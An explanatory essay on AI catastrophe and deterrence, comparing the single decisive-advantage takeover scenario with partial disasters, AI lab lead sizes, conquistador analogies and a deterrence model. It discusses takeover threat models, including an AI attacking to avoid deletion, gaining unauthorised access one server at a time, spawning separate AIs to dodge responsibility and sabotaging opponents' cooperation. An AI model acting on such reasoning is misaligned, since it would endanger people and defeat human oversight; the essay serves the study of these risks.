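# Does an AI catastrophe require one system that no one can deter, or are partial disasters more likely?

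## Total and partial AI catastrophe, and how the dispute began

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the worst outcome requires one AI system that can defeat every other actor and that no threat can deter. Some argue that AI systems, or people using them, could kill millions without such a system, and that these partial disasters are more likely.

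Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A total catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Extinction alone would be too narrow a definition, because people could survive but no longer be able to choose their future. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) repeats two examples of such existential catastrophes from his colleague Toby Ord: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

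A partial catastrophe is a disaster of great but limited scale from which humanity can recover. The usual minimum is ten million deaths, a figure that goes back to a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The book set the threshold at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). There is no maximum death toll as long as humanity can recover, so a war that killed a billion people would still be partial if the survivors could rebuild.

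An AI system would need less power to cause a catastrophe than to take over the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" that would let a system "achieve complete world domination". Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, proposed a lower level in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where catastrophic means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Deterrence is a separate matter from power. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines deterring an agent as persuading it not to act by convincing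 it that acting is against its own interest.

### Where the single undeterrable system comes from

The idea is older than Bostrom's term for it. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines. Each generation could then build a cleverer one until humans were far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, began warning in 2001 that the result would be human extinction if nobody restrained the process, which he believed might take only days or even hours.

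That speed is why the account involves one system rather than many. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days, the project that starts first may finish before its nearest rival has made much progress, and the rival then cannot match the first project's system.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, sets out two questions that Bostrom treated separately: whether one project will gain a decisive advantage, and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major coordination problem. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use its advantage this way. One of Grace's readers illustrated the point with the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. The Americans would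 probably have declined even odds of world supremacy and destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might have accepted them.

Paul Christiano raised an early doubt in a guest contribution to the same guide. He wrote that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. Anyone who expects AI to confer a decisive advantage therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual. Five years later, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported hearing several times that the "original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", in which a single AI from a single project explodes in intelligence all by itself, was very unrealistic.

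### Barrett and Baum's six conditions

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, turned this story into a fault tree, a kind of diagram engineers use to study how systems such as nuclear power plants might fail. The bad outcome is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below. An AND gate means that all the events it joins must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

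At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree stands a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Directly beneath it are two events joined by an AND gate. A takeoff must give the superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage, and the superintelligence must then act unsafely. Each of these rests on three conditions, which makes six in all:

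1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible. Barrett and Baum cite sceptics who doubt that people will ever build an AI of even human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could go on to improve itself.
2. Humans create a seed AI, meaning a system that can become superintelligent by improving itself again and again.
3. Containment fails. Containment covers any measure that keeps a system from gaining a decisive advantage, such as limits on self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, or other AI systems that stop it.
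4. Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative of its own accord. Others disagree, among them Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous: a system built to play good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better.
6. Nobody deters the system from acting unsafely.

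This kind of catastrophe happens only if all six conditions are met. The lower branches of the tree show many ways to meet each condition. For instance, a seed AI could be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain.

Barrett and Baum treated every condition in the tree as either true or false. They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would need much more research. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) soon did some of that research in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the model for an initial quantitative analysis and found that the estimated risk can depend greatly on which experts one believes.

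Barrett and Baum give deterrence only a few lines in their 2016 paper. They allow that a system with unsafe goals and a decisive advantage might still hold back under threat, but they attribute to Bostrom the opposite claim, that such a system could not be deterred. If Bostrom is right, the deterrence condition in the tree is met automatically once containment fails, which would leave only five conditions whose probabilities need to be multiplied.

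Whether Bostrom is right depends on how much "world domination" includes. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could succeed against the dominant party. On that reading, Bostrom's claim is close to true by definition. On a weaker reading, the system only has to win eventually. Its opponents could still inflict heavy losses before being defeated, and the prospect of those losses might deter it from attacking. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses the stronger reading, counting an advantage as decisive only if it removes the victim's ability or will to retaliate, or lets the attacker easily absorb the retaliation.

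The model is also looser than the account it came from because takeoff can produce "one or more" superintelligences. So the insistence on a single system comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, not from the six conditions.

Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the paper and without endorsing the view, that losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic for humanity. In their model, a superintelligence that could dominate the world but does no harm is not a catastrophe. If permanent loss of control does count as a total catastrophe, the conditions about goals and deterrence may be unnecessary, and the first three might be enough. It would still take an argument to show that those three conditions lead to loss of control. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that much of the literature tries to establish that AI systems might seize vast amounts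 of power, and that this does not yet show that humans would lose theirs.

### Sotala's objection

Sotala complained that most discussion of the danger followed one scenario, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes its creators and takes over the world. He thought this was possible and considered it an important extreme case. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists earlier work in which he had described ways for an AI to gain a decisive advantage, including some without self-improvement. But focusing on one scenario makes others easy to miss, and a scenario with many specific details gives critics many places to object. Sotala preferred a list of alternatives, any one of which could end badly.

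Sotala first distinguished superintelligence from what he called crucial capabilities. People worry about a superintelligence because they assume it has the abilities needed to take over the world. A system that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be just as dangerous. Sotala concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good a system must be at any of these to be dangerous depends on the defences it faces, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous. He also noted that causing enormous damage does not require superhuman ability, because whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

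The second step introduced the major strategic advantage, which lowered the bar from achieving domination to causing catastrophic damage. Suppose an AI launches a plan too early and kills hundreds of millions of people before the plan fails. The AI never had a decisive advantage, so it would hardly count as a risk under a scheme that includes only decisive advantages. The full argument appeared the next year in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019).

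Sotala's definition is broad enough that, by his own nuclear example, some people have held a major strategic advantage for decades without using it. It covers anyone able to cause a catastrophe, whether or not they would. Any system with a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense also has a major one, since a system able to dominate the world can also do it catastrophic harm. A major advantage is therefore at least as likely to arise as a decisive one. This does not settle whether a partial or a total disaster is likelier, because a system with a decisive advantage might cause a total disaster without causing a partial one first.

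### Invulnerable and unresponsive systems

An AI system can be "undeterrable" in two senses. It may be invulnerable, meaning that nobody can hurt or stop it, or it may be unresponsive, meaning that threats do not change its behaviour, whether or not anyone could stop it.

Nuclear strategy has examples of both invulnerable and unresponsive actors. Mutually assured destruction rests on the expectation that a country will survive a first attack and hit back hard enough to make the attacker regret it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes how this can fail. An attacker might become invulnerable to retaliation by destroying every missile and submarine on the other side, or by protecting its own population with shelters and missile defences. Terrorists and some dictators may be unresponsive to the threat of retaliation because they don't care about their own lives or those of their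 fellow citizens, but ordinary force may still be enough to stop them.

People can still use force against an unresponsive system by shutting it down, cutting off its resources or destroying its hardware. Force does not work against an invulnerable system, which only its own goals could restrain. States do sometimes restrain themselves in this way. In the early Cold War, according to the same essay, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior military officers were among those who argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. His objection to the deaths falls under Barrett and Baum's conditions on goals. Deterrence would have required the Soviet Union to threaten something he feared.

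Bostrom's claim about decisive advantage is about invulnerability. It doesn't apply to a weak system that threats fail to deter, which is a real possibility. The table shows the combinations of two properties, whether a system is invulnerable and whether threats can deter it, assuming its aims are harmful to people.

| | Threats can hold it back | Threats cannot hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Able to defeat everyone | Standoff. The system could win, but the expected cost keeps it from trying. Total catastrophe becomes possible if the threat loses its force. | Total catastrophe. |
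| Unable to defeat everyone | No deliberate attack while the threats remain credible. Accidents and human misuse are still possible. | Failed attacks that do real damage, in the worst case a partial catastrophe. |

In Bostrom's view, the standoff never happens, because no one could deter a system strong enough to defeat everyone. It could happen under the weaker reading of world domination.

The story of a single dominant system leaves out the bottom right-hand cell. A weak system that ignores threats will lose, but it may do great harm first. It could kill millions if it has a major strategic advantage, and might otherwise cause an expensive incident. In Sotala's example, which he calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many unfinished systems attack at poor odds because each expects a more capable rival to act first. People eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage.

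### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that AI catastrophe requires a system no one can deter can mean either that a *total* catastrophe requires such a system or that *any* catastrophe does.

The claim about any catastrophe is wrong, or at least nobody has given a good reason to believe it. Ten million people could die without any system dominating the world, as the example of the nuclear arsenal shows, and an attacker that people eventually defeat can still kill that many. Barrett and Baum do not make the claim. They say that other AI scenarios may also do great harm, and that they chose theirs because it had attracted enough scholarly and popular attention to merit separate treatment. Their six conditions are necessary for one type of catastrophe, so the model gives no grounds for concluding that a world without superintelligence is safe from AI disasters.

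The mix-up matters in practice because someone who accepts the broader claim has little reason to prepare for anything except a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that work on catastrophic and existential risk sometimes leads to different recommendations, and cites a model of pathways to superintelligence catastrophe among its examples.

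The claim about total catastrophe is harder to judge, and it could be true even if the other claim is false. A sceptic may grant that AI could kill ten million people and still hold that only an unstoppable system could destroy humanity or rule it for good. But the claim has at least two apparent exceptions. First, an AI might release something that destroys both humanity and itself, in which case it would never have dominated anything. The second exception involves no attack. In the scenario that Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them to turn back. He classes this under major strategic advantage, with many AIs and no single one in command. If the dependence were permanent, humanity would have lost control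 of its future without facing an opponent it needed to deter.

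## How one AI system could become able to threaten everyone else

Bostrom's dominant system would start as one project among several. To become able to threaten everyone else, the project must first be ahead of its rivals, and its AI must then improve fast enough to widen the lead. The people in charge or the AI itself must turn that lead into military, economic or political power, and use that power before the others catch up.

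*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents think that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, whoever has even a small lead will pull away from the rest and then use the same systems to develop weapons. They also expect the leader to keep control of its AI. People who expect the leader to lose control largely agree about how fast AI will progress, but they think the AI itself will end up with the power.

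### How much a lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months, a project *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path is 2^(L/d) times as capable as that rival. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead makes the project twice as capable, and a twelve-month lead makes it eight times as capable.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own doubles. Amadori and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. At that pace, a system with a year's lead could complete tasks only 3.3 times as long as its rivals could. However, the figures they quote, 30-second tasks in March 2023 and 15-minute tasks in February 2025, imply a doubling time of just under five months.

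The ratio between the two projects stays the same as long as both keep doubling at the same steady rate. It grows if the leader doubles faster. For example, if the leader doubles every four months and the rival every six, the ratio doubles once a year. The ratio also grows if progress speeds up for everyone while the rival stays the same number of months behind.

None of these ratios measures power. A system that can finish tasks eight times as long cannot necessarily defeat an army eight times the size. Power also depends on how many copies a project can run, how much money and hardware it has, how well its opponents have prepared, and who controls the copies. Katja Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because the company that made it might have sold them to many customers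 with different goals.

A small ratio can also understate an advantage. One of Grace's readers described a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program rated about 3050, lost 3.5 to 0.5 against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. With a gap of 240 rating points, the stronger side is expected to score about 80 per cent, and the grandmaster's help did not narrow the gap in those four games. A modest edge in skill can therefore win most of the time when both sides start with the same pieces, but a new AI project would start with far fewer resources than the rest of the world.

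### How large the leads are now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines measurements of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

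These are changes in the leading model, and the leading company may stay the same. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after OpenAI's o3 in Epoch AI's list of record-holders. Even so, the top companies are very close together. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. The margin of error on each runs from about 158 to about 170, so either could be the better model.

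Other rivals are months behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

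The lags in months are rough. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close, not four. The lags also cover only models that Epoch has been able to score. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. A company that kept its best system private could have a longer lead than the index shows.

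### Whether growth can widen a lead

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes three ways an AI could gain power too fast for people to react. In a hardware overhang, the world already has more computing power than it can use well, and a new algorithm suddenly lets someone run thousands or millions of AIs on it. In a speed explosion, machines design faster hardware and then run on it, which speeds up their work. People limit the pace of this as long as the machines need them to make the hardware. The third way is Good's intelligence explosion. Any of the three could contribute to the others.

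Such a loop runs away only if each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take just under eight months. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If the growing difficulty exactly offsets the AI's growing skill, every doubling takes four months, and ten take more than three years. If the difficulty grows faster than the skill, progress slows even with AI doing all the research.

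Grace asked her readers why anyone should expect explosive growth from using intelligence to make more intelligence, when investors use money to make more money and expect steady growth. One reader answered that redesigning one's own mind would be an entirely new kind of investment. He added that modern economic growth, which seems steady to people living through it, would look explosive to anyone from a premodern economy.

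The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AI research would produce a single innovation large enough to start such a process. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He wrote that getting many details right mattered more in most big systems. He had left the field twenty years before writing this, long before today's methods were developed.

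So far the index shows little sign of a runaway loop. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The pace since then is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. So the pace increased once and then held steady. This is weak evidence against a loop, because a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of ability and a loop could still start later.

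Today's systems also take a long time to train. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains that early writers such as Yudkowsky imagined an AI more like an old chess program, which relied on logic and search and needed no long training. Such an AI might have taken off in hours or weeks. The essay estimates that language models would take months to years at best, which gives several projects time to take off together.

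The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled this slower kind of takeoff. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to call this slow.

### Christiano's ten-thousandfold gain

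Christiano doubted in Grace's reading guide that AI would let a small group dominate the world. He also estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

When a reader objected that this was too demanding, Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A billion-dollar team would be as productive as an ordinary effort costing ten trillion dollars after the 10,000-fold increase, or one trillion dollars after the 1,000-fold increase.

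A 10,000-fold gain takes 13.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the team would need a lead of 53 months, or nearly four and a half years. The table shows how the leads from the previous section compare. The last column gives the doubling time at which each lead would produce a 10,000-fold gain.

| Lead | Length | Ratio at a four-month doubling time | Doubling time needed for a ratio of 10,000 |
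|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay of a top model | 7 weeks | 1.3 | 4 days |
| o1 over its successor | 3 months | 1.7 | 7 days |
| Closed over open-weight models | 4 months | 2 | 9 days |
| American over Chinese models, average | 7 months | 3.4 | 16 days |
| GPT-4 over its successor | 12 months | 8 | 27 days |

Christiano's figure depends on the team starting with a billion dollars. A project that already spends a hundred billion would need to grow only a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, to reach the same size. At four months per doubling, that would still take a 27-month lead, more than twice as long as GPT-4's.

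Grace gives a reason to expect rivals to keep up for a while. Until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He also described how this could happen without a jump in the AI's own ability. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, since the change would have to be fast and unexpected. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from other technologies.

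### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo accepted the slow takeoff, which he described as roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but argued that one project could still win. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in technology could have taken over the world. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are reasonably common, and a company that hoarded its discoveries might keep one for a few years. He suggested that no country kept a big enough lead during the Industrial Revolution because its rivals had decades to steal ideas and a whole economy to steal them from.

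In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas, meaning the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, with a lead in time, meaning how long the rival will need to get to where the leader is now. A lead in time shrinks automatically when everyone's research speeds up, even if the lead in ideas grows.

Suppose that two projects each gain 100 ideas a year and that one is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year. It discovers 100 of these itself and keeps them secret, but the other 900 come from public research that the rival can also use. After three years the leader is 600 ideas ahead, twice as many as before. But the rival is now gaining 900 ideas a year, so it is only eight months behind.

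Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. The exception is a leader that does much of the world's research itself. He guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a corporation a decisive advantage.

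Secrecy might also help the leader. One reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people, so they might not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it could make up for the shrinking lead.

Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano also turned out to be smaller than he had thought. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. But he does not accept that smaller bodies, such as corporations, could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that small bodies often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", without fighting it. He usually assumes that the corporation's AIs have already taken over the corporation.

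### Winning with a small share of the world

If small groups can take over large ones, a project does not have to outproduce the rest of the world, and Christiano's figure is too high a threshold. A reader of Kokotajlo's review proposed treating economic size as an upper limit on what a takeover requires. A system with more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone, even if it were poor at persuasion. Nobody has a good estimate of the smallest share that would be enough.

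The reader who had objected to Christiano's figure, diegocaleiro, suggested targeting a small but critical part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. He also thought that a project that stole wealth faster than the world economy grew could eventually own most of it. An AI might create other AIs that counted as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for their actions. It might also sabotage cooperation among its opponents, as the Italian mafia did among the police.

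Christiano replied that theft works only if the AI is better at it than everyone else. He thought AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment. If a company became economically dominant, he thought someone was much more likely to seize its assets by force than the company was to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

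An early success could also expose the project. Another of Grace's readers imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops an AI to break codes, analyse business documents and trade. Other traders would notice the fund's success at once, and investigators would then look into it, long before the AI had learned to command robots or influence governments.

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect this power to come mainly from new weapons. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information unreliable. They also warn that whoever controls a superintelligence in the winning country could overthrow its government, and that this might be an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system.

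People who argue that a small force could take over most often cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas as a precedent. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, recounts it in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 people. Cortés asked for an audience with the emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out in 1520.

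When Cortés launched his final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them as well. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and, like Cortés, captured an emperor, but Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo offers the conquistadors' victories as counterexamples to the idea that an AI with few resources would need more strength than the rest of the world combined to take over. He attributes their success to strategic and diplomatic skill and to technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so. He thinks an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one faction has an AI adviser, and the adviser is in charge by the end.

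Others think disease was the main reason for the Spanish conquests. In a reply to the AI Impacts article, one commenter argued that smallpox had broken the Aztec army's chain of command before the final Spanish victory. It had also killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. The commenter argued that this was because Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

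Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. His third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso, supports the later view. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from plague or civil war. In several battles his enemies had more cannon. But he only wanted the ports, a much smaller aim than ruling the empires behind them.

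The conquest of Mexico gives some support to both sides. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox spread through the country, but took the capital for good only afterwards. The conquests show that a small group can take over a large society by recruiting part of it. But they are a poor guide to how big a lead an AI project would need, because the Aztecs knew little about the Spaniards and had no way of attacking Spain.

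### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. One of Grace's readers, JoshuaFox, thought the country could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another, Lumifer, doubted it. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had good air defences, which American bombers would have had to get past because there were no long-range missiles yet. Lumifer expected that the loss of a few cities would have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

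Nobody can test either claim, because the Americans never attacked. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, preventive war did not get beyond a strategy exercise. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb would support Lumifer's claim, because four years is far short of thirty. Grace adds that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, so even a successful attack would not have shown that a small group could do the same.

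The United States tried to use its monopoly on the bomb in diplomacy. It proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put an international organisation in charge of all nuclear technology, but the monopoly was not enough to get the Soviet Union to agree. One of Grace's readers thinks the Soviet Union refused because other countries could outvote the communist ones at the United Nations. Some adherents of the dominance doctrine hope for a similar settlement today. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to press other countries into giving up the most dangerous programmes, without having to attack them.

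The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb. An AI project with a seven-month lead would have far less time than the Americans had. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, intelligence alone may not speed up steps such as running physical experiments and fitting a new weapon into existing forces. Even a weapon that worked might not prevent nuclear retaliation.

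Kokotajlo thinks an AI might become able to threaten everyone else without any new physical technology, by using better software for drones and missile defences, along with cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and propaganda. That would save the time needed to build new weapons. However, the AI would still have to gain control of someone else's drones and missiles before its rivals had software as good.

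## What deterrence requires and whether an AI system could be deterred

A misaligned AI system strong enough to threaten everyone else would still have a reason to hold back if attacking was a bad bet. Four quantities determine whether it is:

- *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds.
- *W* is the value of success to the system.
- *L* is the system's loss if people defeat it.
- *S* is the value to the system of not attacking.

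On average, an attack is worth p·W − (1 − p)·L. A system that picks whichever option has the higher average value therefore attacks when

p·W − (1 − p)·L > S.

Solving for p gives the threshold, the probability of success above which an attack is worthwhile:

p* = (S + L) / (W + L).

Suppose the system values success at 100 and peace at 20, and would lose 10 in a defeat. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30/110, or about 27 per cent. Now suppose the developer is about to delete the system. Success is still worth 100, but not attacking is worth only 1, and the system would lose nothing in a defeat. The threshold falls to 1 per cent, so the system might attack even though it would almost certainly lose.

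People can make an attack less attractive by raising L or S. In the first example, adding 10 to L raises the threshold from 27 to 33 per cent, while adding 10 to S raises it to 36 per cent. As long as the system prefers peace to defeat, a small increase in S has more effect than the same increase in L, because the system gives up the peaceful alternative whenever it attacks but suffers the loss only if the attack fails.

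This difference grows as success becomes more certain. With W fixed at 100, the table shows how large L must be to prevent an attack if S is 20, and how large S must be if L is 10.

| Probability of success | Loss needed to prevent an attack | Value of peace needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 45 |
| 90% | 700 | 89 |
| 99% | 7,900 | 98.9 |
| 100% | No loss is large enough | 100 |

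Bostrom thought that nobody could deter a system with a decisive advantage, because a system that is certain to win has no reason to fear defeat. It could still hold back if peace were worth as much to it as ruling the world. That might be possible if its goals needed few resources, but it would be much harder with Omohundro's chess-playing AI, which can always use more resources.

Retaliation that hurts the system even when it wins works differently, because it reduces W, the value of winning. Suppose the system is certain to win, but retaliation would wipe out 85 of the 100 units it hopes to gain. Attacking is then worth 15 and peace is worth 20, so the system does better by not attacking. This standoff is possible under the weaker reading of world domination.

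*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, draws a similar distinction between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail, for example by arming an ally. This lowers p in the inequality. Deterrence by punishment means making the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds, for example through economic sanctions. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but that it may not be enough unless failure is almost guaranteed. How certain failure must be depends on the attacker's threshold. People would have to convince the first system that its chance of success was below 27 per cent, and the system facing deletion that its chance was below 1 per cent.

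The inequality treats the attack as a single decision, though a system that can wait for better odds has a further option.

### Why human powers held back

Bostrom gave several reasons why people with a large strategic advantage might not use it to take over the world, and argued that these reasons might not apply to an AI.

Risk aversion makes an actor easier to deter. Most people and governments benefit less from each additional unit of wealth or territory, so they will not stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Risk aversion can greatly raise the chance of winning that an actor needs before it will attack. Suppose victory brings 100 units of resources, peace brings 20 and defeat brings none. A system that values every unit equally attacks if its chance of winning exceeds 20 per cent. A system that values resources by their square root values victory at 10 and peace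 at about 4.5, so it attacks only if its chance exceeds about 45 per cent.

An AI's goals may or may not have diminishing returns. A developer could try to build in diminishing returns, but a developer with that much control over a system's goals might be able to make those goals harmless instead.

Human groups have trouble coordinating their own members. Leaders who want to conquer the world depend on officers, engineers and officials, any of whom might reveal the plan or refuse to help. The leaders may also fear one another once they have won. Copies of one AI might share a goal and have less reason to distrust one another. This advantage disappears if, as Katja Grace suggests, different customers control the copies and give them different goals.

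The last restraint is moral, such as Eisenhower's objection to the deaths in a preventive war. An AI that only maximises expected value has no such objections. Developers do try to train their systems not to harm people, and if they succeeded completely, there would be nothing to deter. Bostrom's argument shows that an AI could lack all three restraints, but not how likely that is for a system trained on human writing and corrected by human developers.

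### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's essay includes a checklist for successful deterrence, which draws on work such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. MIRI wrote it to assess whether the United States and China could deter each other from building dangerous AI, but the conditions are general enough to apply to an AI system as well:

1. The attacker cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
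2. The defender can monitor the red line.
3. The defender can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The attacker believes that the defender is able to carry out the threat.
5. The attacker believes that the defender is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain from the action.
7. The attacker responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Drawing a red line is difficult because many preparations for an attack look like ordinary work. MIRI gives the example of autonomous software development, which is acceptable until someone uses it to build a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. That change may happen very quickly. An attacker can also advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. An AI system might do this by gaining access to one account or server at a time. People could draw the line earlier,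 such as at any unauthorised access, but they would then have to respond to many breaches that were never going to lead to an attack.

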